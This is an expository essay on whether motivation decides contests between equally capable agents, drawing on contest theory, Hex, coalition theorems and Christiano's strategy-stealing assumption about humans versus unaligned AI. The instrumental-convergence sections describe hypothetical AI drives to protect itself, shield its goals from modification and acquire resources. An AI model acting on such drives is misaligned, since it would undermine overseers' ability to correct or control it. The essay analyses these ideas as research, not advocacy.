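# Whether motivation decides a contest between equally capable agents, and how to tell where one agent ends and another begins

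## The two questions and the terms they need

In economics and game theory, a contest is a situation in which several parties spend effort or money to win something that not all of them can have. Suppose a commercial firm and a research charity are racing to patent the same malaria drug, with equally good chemists and laboratories and the same amount of money. The firm wants to profit from the patent, while the charity wants to let anyone make the drug cheaply. Does this difference in motivation affect who gets the patent?

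One possible answer is that motivation does not decide the contest. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), calls this the strategy-stealing assumption in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds, roughly, that whatever plan one side uses to gain influence, an equally strong side with other goals can use as well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the opposite possibility seriously in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, where he looks for ways in which good values might have a built-in disadvantage against other values. Judging between these views requires more precise meanings for "want", "equal" and "side" than ordinary talk provides. "Side" also raises the separate question of what counts as one contestant.

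### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by its goals and by what it takes to be true. Such an explanation is good if it helps us predict the system better than a description of its mechanism would. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a person who remarks that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate. Crediting the machine with thoughts doesn't improve anyone's predictions, because a diagram of its valves and coin slot is enough. A chess program's opponent, however, can anticipate its moves by assuming that it is trying to give checkmate and has a correct picture of the board, and could not in practice do so by following the electronics.

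This definition doesn't restrict what the system is made of. List (2021) holds that some organised collectives, including corporations, courts and states, can function as goal-directed agents. On that view, the firm and the charity already qualify as agents.

An ultimate goal is something an agent wants for its own sake (Bostrom's term is "final goal"), and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, describes an agent's ultimate goals as the ones to which it tailors everything else it does. Filing a tax return is one of Bostrom's examples of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but most people in modern societies do it because it avoids trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they care about.

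The same goal can be ultimate for one agent and instrumental for another. Humans seem to value their own survival for its own sake. An artificial agent might not, but as Bostrom argues, it might still try to survive under a wide range of conditions because it can do more for its goals by continuing to exist. So an observer who watches two agents fight to survive learns little about what either ultimately wants. Similarly, the firm and the charity in the patent race both want the patent, but for different reasons.

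### Contests and unit-sum games

*An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, defines a contest as a situation where multiple agents compete for one or more prizes through costly actions such as effort or investment. Elections, lawsuits, lobbying, wars, sports and patent races are all contests. According to the chapter, standard economic theory starts from what each person already owns and studies how they trade it, while contest theory studies how people come to own things and keep them.

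The basic model gives each contestant a payoff:

payoff = *p* × *V* − *c*

Here *p* is the contestant's chance of winning, *V* is what the prize is worth to that contestant, and *c* is the cost of its effort. If the contestants can divide the prize, *p* is a share instead of a chance. A contestant's *p* goes up with its own effort and down with everyone else's. For two sides, *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, sets each side's chance equal to its own effort divided by the total effort, or to one half if neither makes any effort. A side that puts in 30 units of effort against a rival's 10 has a three in four chance of winning. It can still lose, and in this respect the model is closer to a lottery than to an auction.

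Many arguments about goals and winning rely on unit-sum games, in which the players divide a fixed total, so one side's gain is always another's loss. The blog post *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* gives the formal conditions that every player gets a share of at least zero and that the shares add up to one. These games are strategically the same as the more familiar zero-sum games, as a commenter under the post noted, because subtracting an equal share of the total from each player turns one into the other. If two players get 0.7 and 0.3, subtracting 0.5 from each leaves +0.2 and −0.2, which sum to zero, and neither player has any reason to play differently.

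The same post defines a *symmetric* game as one in which players who swap places, and take their actions with them, also swap shares, so no position has an advantage. This is probably the clearest definition of an even match.

Most real contests are not unit-sum, even when the prize is fixed. Suppose a prize is worth 100 to each of two rivals, and each spends 25 competing for it. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is 50 minus the 25 it spent, or 25. Together they gain 50, having spent the other 50 on the contest. If they had spent 10 each, their chances would have been the same and both would have been better off. A unit-sum game has no outcome that both players would prefer to another, so they have nothing to bargain over. In the patent race, the firm and the charity could both gain by agreeing to share their results, but if things went badly, they could also ruin each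 other and leave the disease without a drug.

### Aim, stake and limits

People who ask whether motivation decides a contest may mean different things, so it helps to separate the *aim*, the *stake* and the *limits*.

The aim is what the agent wants. The firm may want profit and the charity cheap medicine, but both have to find the same molecule, and the chemistry is equally hard for both. At first glance, a difference in aim alone does not decide the contest between them.

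The stake is how much winning is worth to the agent compared with what it gives up by making the effort. If the firm has nine other drugs in development and the charity has only this one, the charity will probably put in more of its money and time, which raises its chances of winning.

An agent's limits are what it must not do, or must protect, while it competes, given its goals. If the charity will not recruit patients without explaining the risks to them, and has to keep its village clinics open throughout, the firm has some faster options that the charity lacks. The charity may well lose the race because of these limits, though patients may also trust it more and sign up sooner.

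So in one race between the same two rivals, the answer can be "no" for the aim, "yes" for the stake and "quite possibly" for the limits. In the payoff formula, *V* and *c* represent the stake, and the limits restrict which efforts a contestant may choose. Capability belongs in the rule that turns effort into a chance of winning, since a more capable contestant gets more out of the same effort. The formula has no symbol for what the contestant wants to do with the prize. The model assumes from the start that aims make no difference, so it cannot be evidence that they don't.

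An agent's aim usually also affects its stake in winning and the limits on what it will do to win. The charity cares about patients, which explains both why it wants the drug and why it won't mislead the people it tests the drug on. An owner who wants a comfortable retirement has little use for a second fortune, whereas one who wants to run the largest company on earth can use any amount of money and will fight for the next million as hard as for the last. In such cases the aim affects the result through the stake or the limits. That leaves two questions. Does the aim matter when the stakes and limits are the same? And do agents with different aims tend, in practice, to have different stakes and limits?

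### What "equally matched" holds fixed

Capability is what an agent can do in a contest if it tries its hardest. It includes strength, resources, skill and intelligence. It also has to include position, since two equally good generals are unevenly matched if one already holds the hill. *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* raises this point when discussing how one agent might copy another's plan. The copying agent has to adapt the plan, because which action gains resources depends on relative facts such as where the agent is.

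Calling two agents otherwise equally matched means holding all of this fixed and letting only their goals vary. Bostrom argues that this is possible for intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. But for most pairs of goals, we can imagine without contradiction two equally intelligent agents, one with each goal. The thesis is about which agents could exist, and it doesn't imply that they would all do equally well in a fight.

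The harder problem is that some qualities can count as either capability or motivation. If two boxers have the same reach, weight and technique, but only one will carry on with a broken rib, we could call that toughness and list it with his physical gifts, or say that he wanted to win more. Similarly, a company that can wait ten years for a return may have unusually patient lenders, which is a resource, or owners who care about their grandchildren, which is a motive.

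The mathematics does not distinguish these. Suppose that each unit of effort reduces a contestant's payoff by *k*, so that the payoff from effort *g* is *p* × *V* − *k* × *g*. Dividing by *k* gives *p* × (*V*/*k*) − *g* and changes none of the contestant's choices, so only the ratio of *V* to *k* affects what the contestant does. A boxer who values the title at 100 and finds effort half as unpleasant as other people do will therefore behave exactly like one who values it at 200 and finds effort as unpleasant as others do. Someone who watches only how hard they fight cannot tell which of them minds effort less and which cares more about winning. A contestant's *k* can also be low for reasons other than motivation, such as a firm's cheap electricity. Some theorists who use the same formula treat *V* as a measure of the player's skill.

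The phrase "if it tries its hardest" counts trying as part of motivation, not ability. This has an awkward consequence, which philosophers know from attempts to define ability. A person with a phobia of red sweets would succeed in picking one up if she tried, but she cannot bring herself to try. By the definition used here, she has the ability to pick one up, and a soldier who would win if he stood his ground, but cannot make himself stand, has the ability to win. One could reasonably draw the line between ability and motivation elsewhere.

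The line between capability and motivation still has to be drawn somewhere, because at either extreme the definitions alone settle the original question. If capability includes everything that helps an agent win, then neither of two equally capable agents can have an advantage, and motivation is irrelevant by definition. If every difference in effort, nerve and endurance counts as motivation, then motivation obviously decides some contests.

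A rough way to tell motivation from capability is to imagine that the two rivals exchange their ultimate goals and keep everything else. Motivation is whatever moves with the goals, and capability is the rest. A paratrooper's drilled steadiness under fire would stay with him, so it counts as capability, while a father's readiness to die for his children would move with his concern for them, so it counts as motivation. The test sorts the common cases, but it isn't perfect. The paratrooper may have endured the drill only because he believed in the cause, and his steadiness may fade once he no longer does. The test also suggests looking for a measure of capability taken apart from the contest, or a record of the same agent competing when less depended on the result. Either is much better evidence than the fact that one rival fought harder, which motivation or capability could explain.

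### Counting the contestants

So far the firm, the charity and the boxer have each counted as one agent. Judges score the boxer as a single contestant, but his body consists of trillions of cells, which cooperate when he throws a punch and can also compete with one another, as happens in cancer. To *individuate* things of some kind, here agents, is to decide what counts as one of them. A *sub-agent* is a part of an agent that can itself be described as pursuing goals. A company's sales department is plausibly one, but it is much less clear whether a cell is.

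A body does not always show where one agent ends and another begins. Bostrom considers a population of advanced software agents that can duplicate themselves, change bodies, and swap memories and skills. He suggests that it might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons, and that for some purposes it would be better to count its members by their final values than by their bodies, memories or abilities. Counted this way, a thousand machines that serve one final goal could be a single agent. Motivation would then be both a possible cause of victory and what determines who the contestants are.

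Before we can call two contestants equally matched, we have to decide where each one begins and ends. The charity's two hundred chemists may be a match for the firm's two hundred if each group acts as one agent, but they may be no match if half of them are competing with their own colleagues for promotion.

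## The argument that goals make no difference between equals

Leave aside for now the problem of counting contestants, and let the firm and the charity each be one agent. The argument that their aims make no difference to who wins has three steps:

1. The same means, such as money, safety and allies, serve most ultimate goals.
2. An agent can copy a plan for getting those means even if the plan's author has different goals.
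3. So equally capable agents end up with equal shares of the means, and their goals affect only what they do with them.

### The same means for different ends

Step 1 is called *instrumental convergence*. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves from harm, protecting their goals from modification, and acquiring resources. Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

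That inference is open to question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help most agents from the claim that most agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may still not obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the underlying objection that convergence scenarios tend to picture an agent as having one overriding goal, which determines all its instrumental goals, whereas it holds that real agents have to compromise between several goals.

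Thorstad is criticizing the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity, but his distinction matters just as much between two equals. If money is useful to both the firm and the charity, it follows that each *could* end up with half of it. To conclude that each *will*, we also have to assume that both want it equally badly (equal stakes) and are willing to use the same methods (equal limits). Differences in stakes and limits are two of the ways in which motivation might decide the contest.

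Usefulness also depends on the goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. He shows that if one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer it. This partly supports step 1. The result applies to survival, for instance, because a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power will predict what agents choose regardless of their goals.

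His proof compares two kinds of power. With ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it choose one outcome and make that outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, because that makes a good outcome certain instead of giving it eleven chances in twelve. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers to boost it, which gives one chance in four instead of one in nine.

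These agents differ only in their aims, but they want different kinds of power. If each held the kind that the other preferred, both would gain by swapping. There is therefore no single quantity of "means" for them to divide equally. Step 1 is more convincing for money or energy, which an agent can turn into many other things. It is also more convincing, as Tarsney notes, for contests in which the winner comes close to absolute power, since the ability to bring about any outcome is useful whatever an agent wants.

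Equal shares may also advance the agents' goals by unequal amounts. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments for convergence need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and I think arguments about shares need one too.

Half of a large research budget might nearly guarantee a malaria drug but do almost nothing for an agent that wants to settle another galaxy. An agent must also keep its goals for its share to serve them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes the usual view that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals.

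### Nash's argument about Hex

The idea of stealing a strategy comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom edge, and the other the left edge to the right. In the late 1940s the mathematician John Nash proved that the player who moves first can force a win, though his proof doesn't include a winning strategy.

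Hex cannot end in a draw, because a full board always contains exactly one winning connection. In a finite game without draws, chance or hidden information, one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's winning strategy from then on. If the strategy's next move is where his ignored stone already stands, he places another stone anywhere instead. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so he wins. But both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

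The proof works without the first player watching anybody or learning a rival's secrets, but the game must be the same from both sides, and an extra move must never be a disadvantage. Chess fails the second condition, because in some positions any move makes things worse for the player who has to move. Go usually fails the first, because White gets extra points to make up for moving second.

When two perfect players play Hex, the one who moves first always wins, so Nash's result does not show that equals draw. The first player wins because of position, which is part of capability as defined earlier.

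The players' aims in Hex differ only in direction. Reflecting the board turns any plan for connecting top to bottom into a plan for connecting left to right, but no such reflection turns a plan for making a profit into a plan for providing cheap medicine. The general argument therefore needs step 1, because if the firm and the charity both need the patent, a plan for getting it serves either of them.

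### Coalitions that copy

Jessica Taylor proved a result about symmetric unit-sum games, where players in equal positions divide a fixed total. This setting is closer to a contest over resources because many players can act at the same time. A *policy* here is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness.

Let *k* be a whole number greater than one. If a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, then, given everyone else's policies, it has a policy that secures an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. This holds whatever the unknown facts about the environment are.

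To see why, we can treat everyone outside the coalition as one rival group. This group has at most 1/*k* of the players, so the coalition can form *k* − 1 groups of the same size, perhaps with some players left over. If each of these groups adopts the rival group's policy, all *k* groups have the same expected share, because the game is symmetric. Together they can't get more than the whole, so the rival group expects at most 1/*k* and the coalition gets the rest.

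For example, suppose 99 of 100 equally powerful groups have formed a coalition against the last one. Here *k* is 100. If each of the 99 adopts the lone group's policy, every group expects 1% of the total, and the coalition expects 99%. With two equal sides, *k* is 2, and a side that copies the other expects at least half.

The groups have to copy the policy and not just the action. For example, the 100 groups might each choose red or blue, with those who chose the rarer colour dividing the prize. If there is a tie or only one colour, everyone shares equally. The lone group tosses a coin to choose. If the other 99 all follow one separate coin toss, half the time the lone group is the only one with its colour and takes everything. If each of the 99 tosses its own coin, the lone group's expected share falls to 1%.

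A minority has no such guarantee, since it doesn't have enough players to copy the majority. Taylor also proved that a minority can do almost arbitrarily badly. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number split the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, each of the other 49 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Together, the 49 can expect less than 0.1% of the prize, though each is as capable as anyone in the majority.

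This majority depends on keeping its secret, and small groups may find it easier to spy on large ones than the other way round. The 99% guarantee is less vulnerable to spying because the coalition doesn't need to keep one secret among all its members. Each copying group only needs to coordinate among as many players as the rival group has.

A majority can do worse than its numbers would suggest. In one game, five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour pay 1 each, and those who chose the rarer colour divide the money. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays. Suppose two players agree that one will choose red and the other blue. If the other three all choose blue, the red ally collects 4 and the blue ally pays 1, so the other three lose 3 in total. If they split two and one, three of the five players pay 1 each and two collect 1.5 each, so the other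 three lose only 0.5 in total. They can't do any better, even if they see the allies' choices before making their own.

So a majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game, which is consistent with Taylor's theorem. Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by 5 turns the game into a unit-sum game, and the three players' best result becomes (3 − 0.5)/5, or half the total. Because they make up 60% of the players, which is between a half and two thirds, the theorem guarantees them only half. Two of them can copy the alliance, but the third has no partner, and the others profit at his expense. When the coalition divides exactly into groups of the rival's size, as with 99 against one, its guaranteed share equals its share of the players. The guaranteed share therefore depends on how we count the players.

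The theorem's players all want a bigger share of the same total, so it doesn't test whether different aims matter. It also assumes that power is something to be divided. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, which gives each of them complete power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive once they want different toppings and stop deferring.

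### Christiano's assumption

paulfchristiano applies this reasoning to a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people don't want it to have, controls 1%. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of *flexible influence*. This means resources and power whose use the holder can decide later, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. If the assumption is true, 99 groups of humans can each do as well as the AI, and humanity can expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

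He has several reasons for finding this plausible. One of the main ways preferences affect the future is through the resources of the agents who hold them, and most ways of gaining resources work whatever the agent prefers. A copier can run the same business and pay the profits into a different bank account. He also expects agents with different preferences to move towards efficient outcomes, where no change would benefit everyone, leaving only the question of how much weight each agent's preferences get. Finally, he thinks people today can do little to change what is achievable in the long run, apart from causing extinction. Colonising space a few decades earlier would make little difference to resources that last for millions of millennia. If he is right, the contest is fairly close to a unit-sum game.

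Some strategies are harder to steal. For example, an agent might prefer to collaborate with people who share its values. A copier gets the same benefit only if its own values are at least as common, so a majority can steal this strategy from a minority but not vice versa. A parliament might also have obscure rules that favour one set of values. The other side may then have to set up a different parliament, and he isn't sure even that would be enough.

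He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it might fail. He lists eleven possible failures, which the table groups by whether they work mainly through aim, stake or limits. The grouping is not his, and some failures could reasonably go in a different group.

| Works through | Possible failure, with his number |
|---|---|
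| Aim | AI may be easier to build for some goals than for others (1) |
| Aim | Values drift from one generation to the next (2) |
| Aim | Effective institutions may be easier to build around some values (3) |
| Aim | Some values may be easier to persuade people of (6) |
| Aim | Agents with simple, explicit values may coordinate more easily (9) |
| Stake | A minority may gain by threatening destruction (7) |
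| Stake | Agents that don't mind destroying the world can take more risks (8) |
| Stake and limits | People also care about the present and about how they gain resources (11) |
| Limits | Humans need to stay alive (4) |
| Limits | Humans need to avoid manipulation while staying in contact with others (5) |
| Unclear | Influence over simulated civilisations may work differently (10) |

Five of the eleven work through aim. In most of these, one side's goals are easier to build machines for, organise around or argue for, even if both sides care equally about winning and have the same scruples. So we can't assume that aim matters only through stake and limits.

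It is hard to say whether an assumption with eleven exceptions is a good approximation or mostly false. paulfchristiano says he has no clean argument for it, and he considers the first exception, in AI alignment, the most important. He also points out that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority, because it can often stop the minority from doing harm. This is reassuring for the 99%, but it doesn't help either of two equal sides.

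### What copying requires

Step 2 is the most demanding of the three. In Taylor's proof, the coalition knows the rival group's policy, but real competitors hide their plans. In the comments under his post, paulfchristiano replies that he means one side can use whatever procedure the other used to find its plan, not that it literally observes and copies the plan. This is a good reply when the two sides are equals. If the charity's strategists are as good as the firm's, they can work out how to get the patent without seeing the firm's plan.

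Wei Dai, a commenter under the same post, doubts that this works when one side hasn't decided what it wants. The unaligned AI is planning for a definite long-term goal, but an AI that serves undecided humans has no such goal. paulfchristiano answers that such an AI can look for a strategy useful for many long-term goals. But that strategy may be less efficient than one designed for a single goal. For example, a firm that is certain about its drug can build a factory that makes only that drug, while a charity still deciding between drugs may have to pay more for equipment that can make several.

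Wei Dai also gives the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person can see that the AI is getting better positions, but can't do the same without handing every decision to an AI of his own that plays simply to win. If he insists on understanding each move before he allows it, he will miss moves too subtle for him. His AI may be just as strong as its opponent and still lose because of this limit.

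To copy a rival's plan, an agent must also be in an equivalent position or adapt the plan to its own. A landlocked country can't use a plan to blockade a harbour with ships. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gaining resources. The landlocked country would then copy the idea of cutting off trade and close a mountain pass instead. She acknowledges that it isn't obvious how to interpret a rival's behaviour in this way.

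Some plans work only once. If the firm signs an exclusive contract with the only hospitals that can test a malaria drug, the charity can't copy it afterward. That doesn't necessarily mean the firm's aim gave it an advantage. If the charity was equally able to think of the contract and equally likely to sign it first, the two had equal chances beforehand, even though one ended up with everything. Step 3 is therefore best read as a claim about expected shares, not the final result.

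The more serious difficulty is that some plans depend on the aim itself. The firm can raise money by promising investors a share of the profits, which the charity can't do if it means to sell the drug at cost. The charity can ask for donations and volunteers, which the firm would have trouble getting. Each side may know exactly what the other is doing and still be unable to copy it. The two advantages might happen to be the same size, but equal capability gives us no reason to expect this.

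## How much the prize is worth to each side

Suppose now that neither side's aims bring it extra money or volunteers, so the two are equally capable, but the charity wants the patent more. The charity values it at 2 and the firm values it at 1. Each unit of effort costs either side 1. Each side counts as one agent, knows both values, and doesn't care how its rival fares.

An agent's aim can easily make the prize worth more to it than to its rival. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) discusses a consumer group and several producers who lobby over a public utility. A producer that wins gets the monopoly profit. If the consumers win, they keep that money through lower prices and also gain from buying more at those prices, so the prize is worth more to them. A charity that counts its patients' gains as its own is in the same position as the consumers,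 so it may value the patent more than the firm does simply because of its aim.

How much this helps the charity depends on how effort decides the winner. Economists have three standard models.

### Effort as lottery tickets

In the lottery-like model from earlier, called the Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the charity's effort is *x* and the firm's is *y*, the charity's expected payoff is 2*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*, and the firm's is *y*/(*x* + *y*) − *y*.

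Each side adds effort until the expected gain from a little more only equals the extra effort. The charity's chance of winning rises with its effort at the rate *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so the charity stops when 2*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The firm stops when *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if *x* = 2*y*. The first condition then becomes 2*y*/(9*y*²) = 1, so the firm's effort is 2/9, the charity's is 4/9, and the charity wins two times in three.

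*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) shows that when two rivals are equally strong, each makes an effort proportional to how much it values the prize. If one side values the prize ten times as much as the other, it makes ten times the effort and has a 10 in 11 chance of winning.

The charity gains part of its advantage by discouraging the firm. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that when the favourite's prize becomes more valuable, the favourite tries harder and the underdog tries less. If the charity's value rises from 2 to 4, its effort rises from 0.44 to 0.64, while the firm's falls from 0.22 to 0.16, though nothing about the firm has changed. Raising the underdog's value makes both sides try harder. If the firm also valued the patent at 2, each would exert 0.5 and their chances would be even.

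How much each side values the prize matters less when luck plays a larger part in the outcome. Some versions of the model raise each side's effort to a power before comparing the two, and a lower power means that extra effort makes less difference. With a power of one half, the charity still makes twice the firm's effort but wins only 59% of the time.

### The greater effort wins

In an all-pay auction, whoever makes the greater effort wins for certain, and the loser's effort is wasted. Both sides have to vary their effort unpredictably. If the firm always made an effort of 0.6, the charity would make a slightly greater one, and the firm would then do better by making none.

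We can work out how unpredictable the firm's effort must be from what each side could gain. The firm will never spend more than 1, because the patent isn't worth more to it. The patent is worth 2 to the charity, so the charity can guarantee itself a profit of about 1 by spending just over 1. It will spend less only if that is equally profitable on average. An effort of *x* between 0 and 1 brings the charity an average profit of 2 × (the chance that the firm spends less than *x*) − *x*. For this to equal 1, that chance must be (1 + *x*)/2. This approaches one half as *x* approaches zero, so the firm spends nothing half the time. The rest of the time, it picks an effort between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely.

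The firm is willing to stay out, which earns it nothing, so it must also make no profit on average when it competes. Spending *x* breaks even only if the chance that the charity spends less than *x* is exactly *x*, which means that the charity also picks evenly between 0 and 1.

The charity wins whenever the firm stays out, and wins half the time when the firm competes, because both then choose in the same way. Its overall chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/4, or three quarters. This is the two-player case of a result that Baye and colleagues credit to Hillman and Riley.

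The charity behaves here exactly as it would if it valued the patent at only 1. Its higher stake helps because the firm knows about it and gives up half the time. If a third contestant joins and the values are 2, 1 and 0.99, the third never spends anything, even though it values the patent almost as much as the second does.

Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, study a series of battles in which each battle is an all-pay auction and the prize goes to the first side to get far enough ahead. They find that if the rules don't favour either side, the one that values the prize more wins it more often than it would in a single auction, and the two sides waste less effort. They work out who has the advantage at any point by discounting each side's prize for the number of battles it would still have to win in a row. Suppose each further battle reduces the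 prize's present value by 10%, and the prize is worth 2 to the charity and 1 to the firm. The charity would have the advantage even if it needed six more victories than the firm did, but if it needed seven more, the firm would have the advantage.

### The longer wait wins

In a war of attrition, both sides pay for as long as they hold out, and the first to quit loses. Strikes and price wars often work like this. Suppose holding out costs each side 1 per month. The patent is then worth two months of waiting to the charity and one month to the firm.

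In one equilibrium, both sides quit at random times. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The charity is willing either to quit or to stay only if its expected gain from the chance that the firm quits in the next moment equals what it loses by waiting. The prize is worth 2 to the charity, so the firm must quit at a rate of 1/2 per month. By the same reasoning, the charity must quit at a rate of 1 per month, because the prize is worth only 1 to the firm.

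The charity is therefore twice as likely as the firm to quit first. It wins only one time in three, because caring more about the prize makes it more likely to lose.

This happens because each side's rate of quitting depends on the other's stake. If the charity quit more slowly, the firm would no longer find it worthwhile to wait and would leave immediately. In the all-pay auction, the charity's behaviour also depended on the firm's value, but the charity could always win by spending just over 1. In this equilibrium of the war of attrition, no fixed amount of waiting guarantees victory, because the firm might hold out for any length of time.

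The table below gives the charity's chances in each model. The last column gives its chances if it valued the patent ten times as much as the firm does.

| Model | Chance for the keener side | Values 2 and 1 | Values 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest | V1/(V1 + V2) | 67% | 91% |
| All-pay auction | 1 − V2/(2 × V1) | 75% | 95% |
| War of attrition, random quitting | V2/(V1 + V2) | 33% | 9% |

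### Should we believe the war of attrition?

Most theorists doubt the equilibrium in the last row. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls it "quirky" and notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found it troubling. They suggested that the weaker player should concede immediately.

In another equilibrium, the firm expects the charity to hold out for a long time, so it quits at once and the charity wins without losing anything. The reverse is also an equilibrium, with the charity quitting because it expects the firm to hold out for a long time. There are other equilibria in between, so the model by itself is consistent with any chance of the charity winning, from 0 to 100%. To get a prediction, we need a reason to choose one equilibrium over the others.

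Biologists have looked for that reason in evolution. Hammerstein and Parker (1981), in *The asymmetric war of attrition*, studied contests between animals that differ in the costs or benefits of fighting. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once almost every animal follows it, natural selection stops any rare alternative from spreading. Quitting at a random time can be evolutionarily stable when all contestants are alike. An animal that always waits longer than average does no worse against ordinary opponents, but it does badly against others like itself, which keeps its kind rare.

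Suppose that every fight is between a hungry animal and a well-fed one, and each knows which it is. A mutation that changes only how an animal behaves when hungry never affects both sides of a fight, because a hungry animal's opponent is always well fed. Nothing keeps the mutation rare, so the population can drift away from the balance that random quitting depends on.

That leaves fixed conventions, such as "fight when hungry, retreat when fed" or its opposite. Parker and Rubenstein's *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* explains that biologists had thought either convention could be stable if the animal that stays would fight hard enough when challenged. It also notes that animals following either convention normally don't show how hard they would fight. Selection therefore has little effect on their willingness to fight, which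 may weaken over time.

With values of 2 and 1, the sensible convention can survive more of this weakening. The keener animal only has to be ready to wait longer than 1, half of what the prize is worth to it. Under the opposite convention, the less keen animal must be ready to wait longer than 2, twice what the prize is worth to it. The keener animal is therefore more likely to win, but the opposite convention is still possible if everyone reads the roles correctly and the threat stays strong.

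*Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) models contests in which each side knows how much it values the prize but not how much its rival does. If the two contestants come from populations with the same range of values, there is one equilibrium in which they use the same rule and the one with the higher value always wins. There are also infinitely many equilibria in which they use different rules and the one with the higher value can lose, and these also meet the usual test of evolutionary stability. They require only that the populations differ in something visible, such as age or colour, even if it has nothing to do with the prize.

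For example, suppose the values birds place on the territory are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both populations. In one of these equilibria, a blue bird that values the territory at 0.9 gives up at the same moment as a red bird that values it at 0.5. Blue birds then win only about 18% of their fights with red ones. Neither capability nor motivation explains the difference, because the two populations are equally capable and value the territory equally on average.

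### A small chance of never quitting

Nalebuff and Riley suggest adding to the model a small chance that a contestant becomes enraged and never gives in. The model then has only one equilibrium, and if the two populations have the same range of values, the contestant who values the prize more wins.

A similar change solves the problem of the charity and the firm, whose values are known. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being too stubborn ever to quit, and neither can tell a stubborn rival from an ordinary one that hasn't quit yet. While both sides are waiting, the charity must still quit at a rate of 1 per month and the firm at 1/2 per month, for the same reasons as before.

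At that rate, the chance that the charity is still there falls to 1% after about 4.6 months. Only a stubborn charity would last that long, so an ordinary firm has no reason to stay after that. But the firm quits more slowly, and the chance that it was still there after 4.6 months would be 10%. Most of that 10% would be ordinary firms waiting for a rival that will never leave. For both sides to run out of ordinary types at the same time, the firm must quit at the very start with 90% probability.

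So the charity wins at once 90% of the time and wins a third of the remaining contests, or about 93% in total. Without the 1%, it won 33% of the time in the equilibrium with random quitting. The higher stake hurt the charity there because it made the charity quit faster if it was ordinary. That faster quitting now helps, because a charity that hasn't quit becomes convincing as a stubborn opponent sooner.

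A reputation for stubbornness can cancel the advantage of having more at stake. If the firm had a 10% chance of being stubborn and the charity still had 1%, the firm would have no need to quit at the beginning, and the charity's chance of winning would fall back to a third. If the firm's reputation were stronger still, the charity would sometimes quit immediately instead.

Myatt combines a change like this with private values. He also tries a time limit on the contest and a rule that makes the winner pay part of what it had been prepared to spend. Under some conditions on the range of values each side might have, all three changes lead to the same result. As the change becomes very small, the side that others *expect* to care less almost always quits immediately, even if it actually cares more. Contestants therefore have a reason to spend money on looking keen. If the change is larger, the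 side that looks weaker leaves quickly but not instantly, and two sides that look nearly alike will still fight.

I think these replies are strong enough to set aside the prediction that caring more makes an agent lose. Caring more still doesn't guarantee a win, because in a war of attrition the other side also has to know, or at least believe, that its opponent cares more.

### Stake and the cost of effort

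In all three models, only the ratio of the prize's value to the burden of each unit of effort matters, as with the boxer who minds effort less. The charity would win just as often if it valued the patent at 1 but the burden of each unit of effort were only 1/2.

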